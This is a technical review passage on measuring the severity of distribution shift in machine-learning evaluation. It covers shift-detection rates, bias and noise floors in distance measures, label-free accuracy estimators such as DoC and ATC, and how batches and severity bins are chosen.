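*Failing Loudly* tested whether shifts could be detected, but a distance that misses a shift will also give the wrong severity. Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, moved and rotated images, removed examples of one class, made adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier), and combined some of these. They applied the shifts to 10, 50 or 100 percent of the eligible examples and tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

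The best representation was an ordinary image classifier's class probabilities, with a KS test applied to each one. With 1,000 test images, this method detected 70 percent of the shifts, compared with 54 percent for KS tests on raw pixels. It detected just over half of the large shifts with 20 images, but only 40 percent of the small shifts with 1,000. Testing features one at a time worked about as well as testing them jointly with MMD, which surprised the researchers.

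Pullu and colleagues reproduced three of the methods, all working from pixels: KS on each pixel, KS on random combinations of pixels, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Broken down by type of shift at 1,000 images, the rates vary widely:

- Combined changes to images and classes were the easiest. All three methods detected every case on MNIST and about 60 percent on CIFAR-10.
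- When examples of one class were missing, MMD detected 60 percent of cases on MNIST and 27 percent on CIFAR-10. The KS methods reached at most 27 and 13 percent.
- On adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, MMD detected 7 percent of cases and both KS methods detected none.

Some of the missing-class shifts were very small. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing a tenth of one class changes only about 1 percent of the data. Adversarial changes are a more serious failure, because they are designed to do harm while barely changing the pixels.

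Much of that failure comes from the representation. In the original study, a KS test on the classifier's output probabilities detected 83 percent of adversarial shifts at 1,000 images, averaged over both datasets. Such an attack changes the classifier's outputs while barely changing the pixels. With the same representation, the test detected only 40 percent of the missing-class shifts.

### Two distances, two rankings

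Two distances can both detect a shift and still rank several shifts differently by size. *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared four databases of mass shootings in the United States. Three are fairly small: one hosted on the data site Kaggle, one from the magazine Mother Jones and one from Stanford. The fourth, the Gun Violence Archive (GVA), holds 6,162 of the 6,968 incidents.

| Pair of databases | Wasserstein-1 | Rank | MMD² | Rank |
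|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVA and Mother Jones | 9.41 | 1 | 0.135 | 5= |
| GVA and Stanford | 8.18 | 2 | 0.135 | 5= |
| GVA and Kaggle | 7.77 | 3 | 0.138 | 4 |
| Kaggle and Mother Jones | 5.01 | 4 | 0.243 | 1 |
| Mother Jones and Stanford | 4.32 | 5 | 0.153 | 3 |
| Kaggle and Stanford | 1.66 | 6 | 0.169 | 2 |

The three pairs that differ most by Wasserstein-1 are the three that differ least by MMD². Kaggle and Stanford are the closest pair on one measure and the second furthest apart on the other, although 90.5 percent of the Kaggle incidents match a Stanford record on year, deaths and injuries.

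Sharma and Sharma also computed the two distances on different features, so the formulas are only part of the reason. They averaged Wasserstein-1 over three numeric features (year, number of victims and age), but computed MMD² on all the features together, with each category turned into a column of zeros and ones. GVA begins in 2013, while the others go back to 1966 or 1982, so the year probably accounts for much of GVA's large Wasserstein-1 distance. Yet the classifiers they tested used neither the year nor the number of victims as an input. If they recalculated the kernel width for each pair, the six MMD² values aren't on a common scale.

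Differences in sample size can't explain the reversal. Even the biased version of MMD² would add at most 1/157 + 1/315, about 0.01, to the score for Mother Jones and Kaggle, the two smallest databases, but that score is more than 0.10 higher than the scores for the GVA pairs.

### The noise floor and batch size

Other distances are much more sensitive to sample size. Take 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and suppose the evaluator knows the reference average exactly. Severity is the squared distance between the batch average and the reference average. In a batch of n examples, the average of each feature has a random error with variance 1/n. Squared errors can't cancel, so the 100 features together add 100/n:

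expected score = squared true shift + 100/n

| Batch size | Squared true shift | Noise floor | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

An unshifted batch of 50 scores 2.0 on average, while a batch of 500 with a real shift scores 1.2. An evaluator who ranked them by raw score would usually put them in the wrong order. If small batches come mainly from small hospitals, those hospitals will seem to have the most unusual patients.

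Wasserstein-1 has the same problem. Hung gives the example of comparing 500 citizens with 50 elected representatives on a left–right scale. Even if both groups came from the same distribution of opinion, the samples would almost never match exactly, and every mismatch adds to the distance.

The bias of the Fréchet distance can be much larger, because it depends on a full covariance matrix. Chen and colleagues proved that, when the features are Gaussian, the usual estimate has a worst-case bias proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. The number of examples needed to keep that bias fixed is therefore proportional to d², and d² is about 590,000 for an encoder with 768 outputs. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives an example with 2,048 features where estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

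Classifier accuracy also has a noise floor. Lu and colleagues calculate that with 4,000 test examples, sampling error can move accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points either way, or about 0.03 in severity. By the same formula, with 100 examples the error can reach nearly 10 points, or 0.2 in severity, which is three times the difference they measured between weeks.

### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to give every batch the same number of examples and use the same reference sample throughout. In the example above, every batch of 500 has a floor of 0.2, so the floor no longer affects the ranking. *HistoFID* (2026), which compares Fréchet distances across encoders for pathology images, matches the sample sizes of each comparison and its reference for this reason.

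Batches of the same size can still have different biases. If a batch's features have a variance of 2 instead of 1, its floor is 200/n. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) similarly found that the bias of the Fréchet distance shrank in proportion to 1/n, but with a different constant for each image generator, so the generators' ranking could change with the sample size.

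Another remedy is an estimator that averages zero when there is no shift. The MMD² formula above already does this, because it averages only over pairs of different examples. The biased version also compares each example with itself, which always gives the highest possible similarity. An unbiased estimate must sometimes be negative, and replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the bias. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), cutting the same sets of images from 600 to 50 raised the Fréchet distance by a median of 29 percent, while an unbiased kernel distance stayed almost flat.

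*Demystifying MMD GANs* proved that no unbiased estimator of the Fréchet distance exists, but evaluators can cancel most of the bias by extrapolation. In one version described by Chen and colleagues, the evaluator splits N examples into a third and two thirds, doubles the distance estimate from the larger part, and subtracts the estimate from the smaller. If an estimate from n examples has bias a/n, the doubled estimate has bias 2 × 1.5a/N = 3a/N and the other also has bias 3a/N, so the two cancel. Smaller bias terms remain, and Chen and colleagues developed estimators that remove those too. For Wasserstein-type distances between sets of images, *MSW* (2026) splits each set into two blocks to build a statistic that averages zero when the sets share a distribution.

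For any distance, evaluators can also measure the floor directly with a same-distribution baseline. Hung recommends pooling the two samples, shuffling them, dividing them into groups of the original sizes and computing the distance, then repeating this many times. The group sizes must match those of the real comparison because the floor depends on them. In the example with 100 features, splitting a reference sample of 10,000 into halves gives a floor of 100/5,000 + 100/5,000 = 0.04, while comparing all 10,000 with a batch of 200 gives 100/10,000 + 100/200 = 0.51.

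An ordinary bootstrap doesn't supply this baseline, because it resamples each observed sample separately and so carries the chance difference between them into every repetition. Shuffling has a smaller flaw when a shift is present, because the pool then includes shifted examples. An evaluator with plenty of reference data can instead draw many unshifted batches of the right size from that data and compare each with the rest.

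Whether to subtract the floor depends on the distance measure. For the squared distance between averages, subtracting it gives the right answer on average, whatever the shift. For Wasserstein-1 on a single feature, subtracting it can overcorrect. Once every batch value lies above every reference value, the distance equals the difference between the two averages. Random errors cancel in that difference, so there is no upward bias to subtract. In that case, it is better to report the floor next to the raw distance.

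Guan and Zhou divided by the floor in their pathology study. This is safe when all batches are the same size, as theirs were, but it distorts the scale when sizes differ. In the example, a squared shift of 1 scores 3.0/2.0 = 1.5 in a batch of 50 and 1.2/0.2 = 6 in a batch of 500.

None of these corrections removes random error, so they can't reliably rank shifts that are small compared with the noise. Pullu and colleagues added shifts of known size to the Trendyol data by changing an artificial label, which they included in the data they compared. They measured distance with a fast approximation of MMD and set its detection threshold from 29 blocks without added shift. When they changed between 5 and 10 percent of labels, the average correlation between the distance and the size of the shift was 0.94. When they changed less than 0.6 percent, the test detected none of the shifted blocks, and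 the correlation was about −0.09.

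## Defining severity by lost performance

A distance measures how much the data have changed, but people who run a model usually want to know how much worse it will perform. Evaluators can instead rank shifts by how much performance drops, which puts a new scanner, a different mix of patients and a change in labelling on one scale. Without labels for the new data, they must estimate the drop, and every estimate depends on an assumption about the shift.

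### Sorting shifts into harm bins

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) sorted shifts by how much they harmed performance to compare methods that estimate a model's error on unlabelled data. The methods did not have access to the shifted data's labels, which the researchers used to sort the shifts and score the estimates.

They made 292 shifts, which they call sparse covariate shifts, from three data tables on income, home-equity credit and health. For each shift, they picked one feature and split the table in two, at the median if the feature was numeric and by separating out one category otherwise. They added a random tenth of one part to the other to form the reference data, and the remaining nine tenths became the shifted data. A model might therefore train mostly on data about younger people and then be applied only to older ones.

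The researchers tested an XGBoost model. Its error on an example is the gap between the predicted probability and the true label, so a prediction of 0.7 for a person whose label is 1 has an error of 0.3. Harm here means the rise in average error from reference to shifted data. It ranged from −0.149 to 0.211, and the researchers divided this range into two bins for shifts that lowered the error and two for shifts that raised it. The table gives the average distance between each method's estimate and the true error.

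| Method | Harm −0.149 to −0.075 | −0.075 to 0 | 0 to 0.106 | 0.106 to 0.211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic projection alignment (EPA) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| SEES, continuous features | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| SEES, discretised features | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Domain classifier | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.111 |

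All five methods give more weight to reference examples that resemble the shifted data, then take the weighted average of the model's errors. They differ in how they choose the weights. The domain classifier learns to tell reference examples from shifted ones and converts its probabilities into weights. The two versions of SEES, a method from 2022, try to learn how much more common each combination of feature values and label has become. EPA, the researchers' own method, gives example i the weight

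wᵢ = exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ξ · Φ(xⱼ))

Here Φ(x) records which of ten ranges each feature falls into, and does the same for the model's prediction. EPA chooses the numbers ξ so that the weighted share of reference examples in every range equals the share in the shifted data. Many sets of weights would satisfy this, and the formula gives the set closest to equal weights, which keeps a few examples from dominating the estimate.

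Kernel mean matching's errors are about twice EPA's on the shifts that helped the model, but 11 and 12 times as large on the harmful shifts. In the third bin it did worse than making no adjustment, since simply reporting the reference error would have been wrong by at most 0.106. Kernel mean matching detected 0.9 percent of the harmful shifts, while EPA detected 76.5 percent.

However, Amoukou and colleagues used a weak version of kernel mean matching, with a linear kernel that matches only the average of each feature. As they point out, a feature split evenly between −2 and +2 has the same average as one split evenly between −1 and +1, though a model may treat the two very differently. A Gaussian kernel would have compared more than averages.

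SEES with continuous features beat EPA in the third bin by 0.012 to 0.014. A difference that small could be due to chance. The researchers give no error bars for these scores because one full evaluation took about a week per method.

Harm bins suit this comparison because every method estimates the error of the same model on the same shifts. They are riskier for comparing models, since a scale based on one of the models being compared reflects that model's weaknesses.

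### A harm bin belongs to one model

Amoukou and colleagues repeated the experiments with a linear model, and the range of harm changed for every kind of shift. In the joint shifts, they also raised the share of positive labels from 20 percent in the reference data to 50 percent in the shifted data. The natural shifts are differences between US states and between years in census data.

| Kind of shift | Harm to XGBoost | Harm to the linear model |
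|---|---|---|
| Sparse covariate | −0.149 to 0.211 | −0.091 to 0.305 |
| Sparse joint | 0.082 to 0.336 | 0.159 to 0.189 |
| Natural | 0.042 to 0.437 | −0.082 to 0.319 |

Every natural shift harmed XGBoost, but some helped the linear model. The effect of the joint shifts varied widely for XGBoost but hardly at all for the linear model, whose four bins are each less than 0.01 wide. The linear model's most severe joint bin, 0.182 to 0.189, falls within XGBoost's second-mildest bin.

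The bins also differ between kinds of shift for a single model, because the researchers divided each range separately. For XGBoost, the third bin covers 0 to 0.106 for sparse covariate shifts, 0.209 to 0.272 for joint shifts and 0.240 to 0.338 for natural shifts. EPA's errors in that bin are 0.014, 0.034 and 0.055 respectively, but the joint and natural shifts also cause much larger performance losses. Using the same boundaries throughout would make the bins comparable, though a given shift could still fall into different bins for different models.

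The pattern of failure also depended on the model. On natural shifts with the linear model, all four methods were least accurate in the bin from −0.041 to −0.001, where the shift slightly helped the model. SEES with discretised features had an error of 0.278 there and 0.044 in the most harmful bin. The first table alone could give the impression that these methods fail mainly when a shift does harm.

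### Averaging over models

Averaging harm over many models makes it depend less on any single one. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dataset Interfaces* for 23 shifts in the background, lighting, style and other aspects of ImageNet pictures, which they generated with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A shift's "absolute impact" is accuracy on ordinary generated images minus accuracy on images with the shift, averaged over a wide range of classifiers.

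Two shifts can have the same average impact but affect individual models differently, so Vendrow and colleagues also plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its ordinary accuracy and measured the slope of the best-fitting line. "In the water" and "studio lighting" had similar impacts, but the slope was steeper for "in the water".

Suppose two models score 60 and 80 percent on ordinary images, and two shifts each lower their scores by 10 points on average. If the first shift has a slope of 1, both models lose 10 points. If the second has a slope of 0.5, the weaker model loses 5 points and the stronger one loses 15. The second shift is milder than the first for the weaker model and more severe for the stronger one. A ranking of shifts by average impact can therefore change when the evaluator adds better models to the pool.

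Averaging also can't correct a test that changes more than the shift it is named for. When Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", a classifier got only 2 percent of the pictures right. This was mainly because the generated plates were almost all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food. The researchers then taught the generator a new "word" for each ImageNet class, learned from that class's training images. When they used these words to generate plates that looked like ImageNet's, adding grass lowered accuracy only from 90 to 75 percent, while emptying the plates lowered it to 6 percent. A harm score for the original pictures would have greatly overstated the effect of grass.

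### Calibrating on one reference model

Evaluators can also define severity levels by the performance of one fixed model. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) used ResNet-50 in this way to build Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark for adaptation methods that keep updating a model on the unlabelled images it receives. To test whether such a method deteriorates over time, the benchmark had to vary the type of corruption while keeping the difficulty constant. ImageNet-C was unsuitable because its corruptions differ so much in difficulty at the same severity level.

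1. Damage each image with two ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, and vary the strength of each from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. Measure ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination. This took more than 463 million damaged images.
3. Choose a target accuracy: 34 percent for CCC-Easy, 17 percent for CCC-Medium or 2 percent for CCC-Hard.
4. Build a long stream of images in which one corruption fades as another grows, always choosing the step that keeps ResNet-50 closest to the target.

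For a fixed model and a fixed set of undamaged images, choosing the accuracy on the damaged images also determines how much accuracy the damage removes. Separate results for each CCC level showed a failure that an average would have hidden. ETA, an adaptation method, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.1 to 41.4 percent on CCC-Easy but lowered it from 17.3 to 1.1 percent on CCC-Medium. Averaged over the three levels and two older benchmarks, ETA still appeared to help, raising accuracy from 20.5 to 25.8 percent.

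The difficulty of each level varies between models. On CCC-Medium, nine networks without adaptation scored between 12.2 and 47.8 percent, and a vision transformer scored 42.0 percent. Press and colleagues report that the transformers' accuracy also stayed stable over the stream, so the calibration kept difficulty steady for them too.

A fixed reference lets later studies use the same scale. *RDumb++* (2026) uses CCC-Medium, also with ResNet-50, but its streams contain 1 million images instead of the original 7.5 million, so an adaptation method that deteriorates slowly has less time to fail. Reference models also become outdated. By 2023, Press and colleagues considered AlexNet, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had used to adjust for difficulty, less relevant.

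*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses several reference models to grade individual examples. The benchmark is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and whose training data is mostly secret. Each reference model flags objects that it matches poorly to the image containing them. Objects that several models flag become candidates for the hard set, and those that only some flag become candidates for the simple set. People then check the candidates. The final benchmark has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple questions. An example can't be graded hard because of one model's peculiarities alone, but it can be because of a weakness that all the reference models share.

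### Estimating harm from confidence

A natural way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. If a model were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence on a batch would equal its accuracy. But models tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in confidence instead. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is

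DoC = average confidence on reference data − average confidence on the batch

Suppose a model has 80 percent accuracy and 85 percent average confidence on reference data, and its average confidence on a new batch is 75 percent. The difference of confidences (DoC) is 10 points, so the estimated accuracy is 70 percent. Using average confidence directly would give 75 percent. The simple version of DoC assumes that the model is as overconfident on the batch as it is on the reference data, which here is 5 points.

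A second version relaxes that assumption by fitting a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from DoC. The evaluator fits the line on many artificially damaged test sets with known labels, then applies it to the new batch. Guillory and colleagues fitted such lines on synthetic shifts and tested them on natural ones, using 12 neural networks trained on ImageNet. The fitted version's accuracy estimates were off by 5.0 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 for the simple version and 9.2 for average confidence. Assuming no loss of accuracy would have given an error of 23 points.

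The researchers also fitted lines to distances between the batch and the reference data. On new kinds of synthetic damage, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as DoC did, both with an average error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts it predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did, so the relation between distance and lost accuracy did not carry over from synthetic to natural shifts. DoC also did poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected to fool a classifier, where its error was 38.9 points, or 29.3 when the researchers fitted the line on natural shifts.

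#### Counting the examples below a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) replaced the average with a count in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps.

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled reference examples that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of those examples below it.
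3. Estimate the error rate on the batch as the share of its examples below that threshold.

If the model gets 20 percent of reference examples wrong and its confidence is below 0.7 on 20 percent of all reference examples, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 35 percent of a new batch, the estimated error rate is 35 percent and the estimated harm is 15 percentage points. The method estimates how many examples are wrong without identifying which ones. It can also use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes, in place of confidence.

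With recalibrated probabilities, the entropy version of ATC missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 points on natural shifts from ImageNet, while the simple version of DoC missed by 5.8. ATC was much less accurate when familiar classes contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds that the model had not seen in training. In one test, its average error rose from 4.2 points on shifts that kept the same subgroups to 11.4 on shifts that introduced new ones. In another, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3.

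#### Adding a distance check

A model's confidence can stay high on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, therefore add a distance check to ATC. They compute each example's average distance to its 25 nearest training examples in the model's internal feature space. They set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of this distance on unshifted validation data, using a separate cut-off for each class when there are enough examples. The combined method counts an example as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its distance is within the cut-off.

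Across 13 tasks, the check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30 percent. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the combined method beat the alternatives at every level of corruption. The table shows how much the effect varied between four shifts.

| Shift | ATC's average error, points | With the distance check |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
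| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The wildlife result got worse because the validation data lacked some of the animals, so the researchers couldn't set suitable cut-offs for them. The digit result shows how much an estimator's accuracy can depend on the model. Garg and colleagues had tested ATC with one type of small network on three sets of digits, including the house numbers, and found an average error of only 2.4 points. Roschewitz and Glocker used 30 models of several types.

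The check can only lower the estimated accuracy, because it counts every distant example as wrong. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that this caution is justified because a false alarm is safer than false confidence. But the check could make a harmless shift look severe on data like the images from the farther hospital in Guan and Zhou's study, which did not reduce performance.

#### Bounds and intervals

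Later researchers have tried to show how wrong an estimate might be. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, note that earlier estimators often overestimate performance under large shifts, when reliability matters most. They build on a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg that looks for a worst case. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on reference data and disagree with it as often as possible on the batch. The resulting bound is

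error on batch ≤ error on reference data + (disagreement on batch − disagreement on reference data) + sampling allowance

Suppose the model's error on reference data is 10 percent, and the critic disagrees with the model on 2 percent of reference examples and 17 percent of the batch. The bound is then 25 percent plus the allowance. At 95 percent confidence, the allowance is about 4 points with 5,000 examples in each set and 12 points with 500.

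Reference data and batches usually overlap, so the critic has to agree with the model on some examples and disagree with it on similar ones. Mishra and Liu give less weight to disagreement in the overlap, which produced tighter bounds that remained reliable in their tests. The bound holds only if the true labels disagree with the model no more than the critic does, and if the same rule assigns labels in both datasets. Ranking batches by this bound orders them by how much performance the model might lose, which may differ from their order by actual loss.

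*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator that compares a model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on an unlabelled dataset. The evaluator then predicts the performance of a model it was not trained on and gives an interval meant to contain the true value at a chosen rate.

### Why no label-free estimate works for every shift

An unlabelled batch shows which inputs have become more common, but not their current labels. Garg and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, an evaluator can determine a classifier's accuracy on the batch only if the reference data and the new inputs together determine the batch's P(y | x), the probability of each label given an input.

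In an invented example, 50 of the 100 patients in the reference data are ill. A medical test is positive for 45 of the ill patients and 15 of the healthy ones. A model that calls patients ill if they test positive and healthy otherwise is right about 45 ill patients and 35 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80 percent. In a new batch of 100 patients, 84 test positive, and nobody knows who is ill.

- Under label shift, the test still detects 90 percent of ill patients and gives a false positive for 30 percent of healthy ones. Getting 84 positives then requires 90 ill patients. The model is right about 81 of them and 7 of the 10 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 88 percent and the harm is −8 points.
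- Under covariate shift, a given result still means what it did before. In the reference data, 75 percent of positive patients were ill and 87.5 percent of negative patients were healthy. The model is therefore right about 63 of the 84 positives and 14 of the 16 negatives, so its accuracy is 77 percent and the harm is 3 points.

The reference data and the new inputs are identical in both cases, so any label-free method must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong in at least one of them. The evaluator can't tell whether the shift helps or harms. Garg and colleagues prove the same point for two overlapping bell curves, where the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier.

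More unlabelled data doesn't solve the problem. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes kinds of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from such data. In pure concept shift, the extreme case, cats and dogs could swap labels while the pictures stay the same. The model's confidence, its internal features and EPA's weights would also stay the same, so each method would show no harm.

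EPA does not assume covariate or label shift, but it does assume that some model could do well on both the reference and the shifted data. Amoukou and colleagues accept that if no such model exists, neither EPA nor any other reweighting method can be expected to work. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly studied these estimators under strong assumptions about the source of a change, although in practice population changes and data faults can occur together.

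A few labels can test an assumption even when they are too few to measure harm precisely. In the medical example, label shift implies that about 96 percent of the new positive patients are ill, while covariate shift implies 75 percent. Checking 50 of those patients would usually rule out at least one of the two, and a result far from both percentages would suggest that the relation had changed in some other way.

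## Forming batches and severity bins

A severity score applies to a batch of examples, so how an evaluator groups them affects every later result. When the evaluator sets the severity, the examples at each level already form a group. Otherwise, the evaluator has to choose the batches, score each one, and divide the range of scores into bins.

### Grouping examples into batches

It is often simplest to group data by time. For the Trendyol data, Pullu and colleagues cut a stream of rows into consecutive blocks and compared each block with one fixed reference sample from before the shift. On other streams, they compared each window with the one just before it. This moving reference can locate a sudden change, but it is a poor basis for severity bins because if the data drift by the same small amount every week, each week's score stays small even after a year.

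Evaluators can also group data by site or user group. Bishi and colleagues compared weekday with weekend traffic, peak with off-peak hours, and the road sensors in one area with the rest. Each forecast covered the next 12 readings, so one made late on a Friday could run into Saturday. They therefore counted a forecast as a weekend one only if all 12 readings fell on the weekend. Sites were harder to compare because a sensor in the held-out area can be compared only with other sensors, whereas a sensor's weekend readings can be compared with its own weekday readings. The held-out sensor's severity score therefore includes ordinary differences between locations.

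An evaluator with one large pool of data can draw batches from it at random, as Guan and Zhou did within each hospital, but such batches all have the same underlying severity. To get a range of severities, the evaluator must first sort the pool by something related to the shift, such as date or scanner.

Mixing mild and severe examples in one batch hides the model's accuracy on each. Suppose severity is the distance the average input has moved, and a model scores 90 percent at severity 0, 88 percent at 2 and 30 percent at 4. A batch drawn half from severity 0 and half from severity 4 has a severity of 2 but an accuracy of 60 percent, far below the model's true 88 percent at that level. If every batch mixes the two in a different proportion, the results fall on a straight line from 90 to 30 percent, and a sudden collapse looks like gradual degradation.

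Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, avoided this by giving each test point its own severity. They simulated the data, so they knew each point's density ratio, which is how common its values are in the test distribution relative to the training distribution. In one problem with four features, a random forest's accuracy fell from 92 percent on unshifted data to 65 percent on shifted data. Within the shifted data, the model still scored 92 percent on points with a ratio of 1 or less, but only 60 percent on points with a ratio above 1.

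Mixing also makes shift harder to detect. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method given 50 images detected 61 percent of shifts that affected all eligible images, but only 24 percent of those that affected a tenth.

For methods that adapt to incoming data, the mix of data in each batch affects accuracy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested one such method, Tent, which works well on batches of 64 images that all have the same kind of corruption. With 15 kinds mixed together, larger batches generally helped, but accuracy stayed below the average from adapting to each kind separately. A fair comparison across severity bins therefore has to keep the batch size and the mix the same.

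### Large batches or many batches

An evaluator with 10,000 labelled examples could form 10 batches of 1,000 or 100 batches of 100. If the model's true accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error of a batch's accuracy is about 1.3 points for the large batches and 4 points for the small ones. Pooling ten small batches in a bin brings the standard error back to about 1.3 points, so the need to estimate accuracy precisely is not by itself a reason to prefer large batches.

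Small batches have noisier severity scores, which can put them in the wrong bin, and averaging accuracy afterwards doesn't correct this. But a larger batch usually covers more days or sites, so it is more likely to mix mild and severe examples. One way to choose a batch size is to draw unshifted batches of several sizes and use the smallest size at which their severity scores vary much less than the width of a bin.

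A bin can also contain less evidence than its number of examples suggests. Traffic readings from the same day share its weather and accidents, so 5,000 readings from three days provide far less evidence than 5,000 independent ones. Bishi and colleagues resampled whole calendar days, rather than individual readings, 2,000 times to get an error range for the weekend shift that did the most harm.

### Choosing the edges

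When the experimenter sets the severity levels, each level can have its own bin. Estimated severity is usually divided into bins of equal width, bins with equal numbers of batches, or bins separated by thresholds with a practical meaning.

Severity scores are often skewed, with many mild batches and a few severe ones. In an invented example, 12 batches of equal size have severity scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 18 and 29. The model's accuracy on them, in the same order, is 91, 89, 90, 90, 89, 88, 87, 88, 86, 84, 70 and 40 percent.

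| Bin | Equal width | Batches | Accuracy | Equal count | Batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 10 | 10 | 88 | 1 to 2 | 4 | 90 |
| Medium | 10 to 20 | 1 | 70 | 3 to 6 | 4 | 88 |
| Severe | 20 to 30 | 1 | 40 | 7 to 29 | 4 | 70 |

The equal-width bins show the fall to 40 percent, but two of the three contain only one batch. The equal-count bins have four batches each, but the severe bin's 70 percent is the average of 86, 84, 70 and 40, so a reader would think the model still did fairly well under the most severe shift.

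The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins also affects measurements of calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that switching between the two changed this error by up to 0.037 for identical predictions. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count bins generally gave less biased results and that the best number of bins depended on the sample size. These findings don't transfer directly to severity, because rare severe batches are often the reason for running a severity test, while calibration error averages over all examples, so rare confidence values hardly affect it.

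Choosing the number of bins also involves a trade-off. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) explains that differences in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide bin, while narrow bins contain too few examples. For the calibration test it analyses, once the bins are fine enough to show the problem, using four times as many bins halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Differences can also cancel inside a severity bin if a model improves in the lower half of the bin and gets worse in the upper half.

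Thresholds with a practical meaning keep bins comparable between studies. In medicine, for example, a kidney filtration rate below 60 marks chronic kidney disease, as *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* notes. For this reason, *Survival Analysis Part IV*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends established cut-offs over quartiles. It also recommends using more than two groups, to show the shape of a trend, with enough cases in each. On a severity scale, a meaningful edge might be a density ratio of 1, or the score of an earlier scanner change that forced a hospital to retrain its model. Quartile edges depend on each dataset, so the most severe quarter of batches at one hospital may be milder than the mildest quarter at another.

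### Fixing the edges before seeing performance

An evaluator who already knows the accuracies can choose bin edges that make the loss look larger or smaller. Suppose the evaluator divides the 12 batches above into two bins. With the edge at the median, between scores 4 and 5, accuracy is about 14 points lower in the severe bin. Moving the edge to between 9 and 18 makes the gap 33 points, and moving it to between 18 and 29 makes it 47. Each figure is correct for its edge, but reporting only the largest would exaggerate the loss. When comparing two models, an evaluator could also pick the edge that most favours one of them.

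Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to a similar practice in cancer research, where a group had derived its cut-offs from the data. He accepted groups of equal size because researchers can specify them without examining the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a medical guideline, likewise treats a split at a percentile chosen in advance as unbiased, but not a cut-off chosen for its low p-value. By the same reasoning, equal-count severity bins are legitimate because their edges depend on severity scores, which do not depend on the performance being tested.

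Bishi and colleagues fixed their protocol and registered their predictions before evaluating any shift. Harm bins, such as those of Amoukou and colleagues, depend on a model's performance by definition, but the evaluator can still fix them before scoring the methods under comparison. Random error will push some batches across an edge wherever the edges are, so it is worth checking that the conclusions hold when the edges move slightly.

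### When the mix of sources changes between bins

Suppose the test data come from two hospitals, one easier for the model than the other. At the easier hospital, the model scores 90 percent under mild shift and 80 percent under severe shift, and at the harder one it scores 60 and 50 percent. The harder hospital supplies 80 percent of the mild bin but only 20 percent of the severe bin.

| Bin | Easy hospital | Hard hospital | Share from hard hospital | Pooled accuracy | Accuracy with equal weights |
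|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 | 60 | 80% | 66 | 75 |
| Severe | 80 | 50 | 20% | 74 | 65 |

Pooled accuracy rises by 8 points, although the model loses 10 points at each hospital. The severe bin looks better because more of its examples come from the easy hospital.

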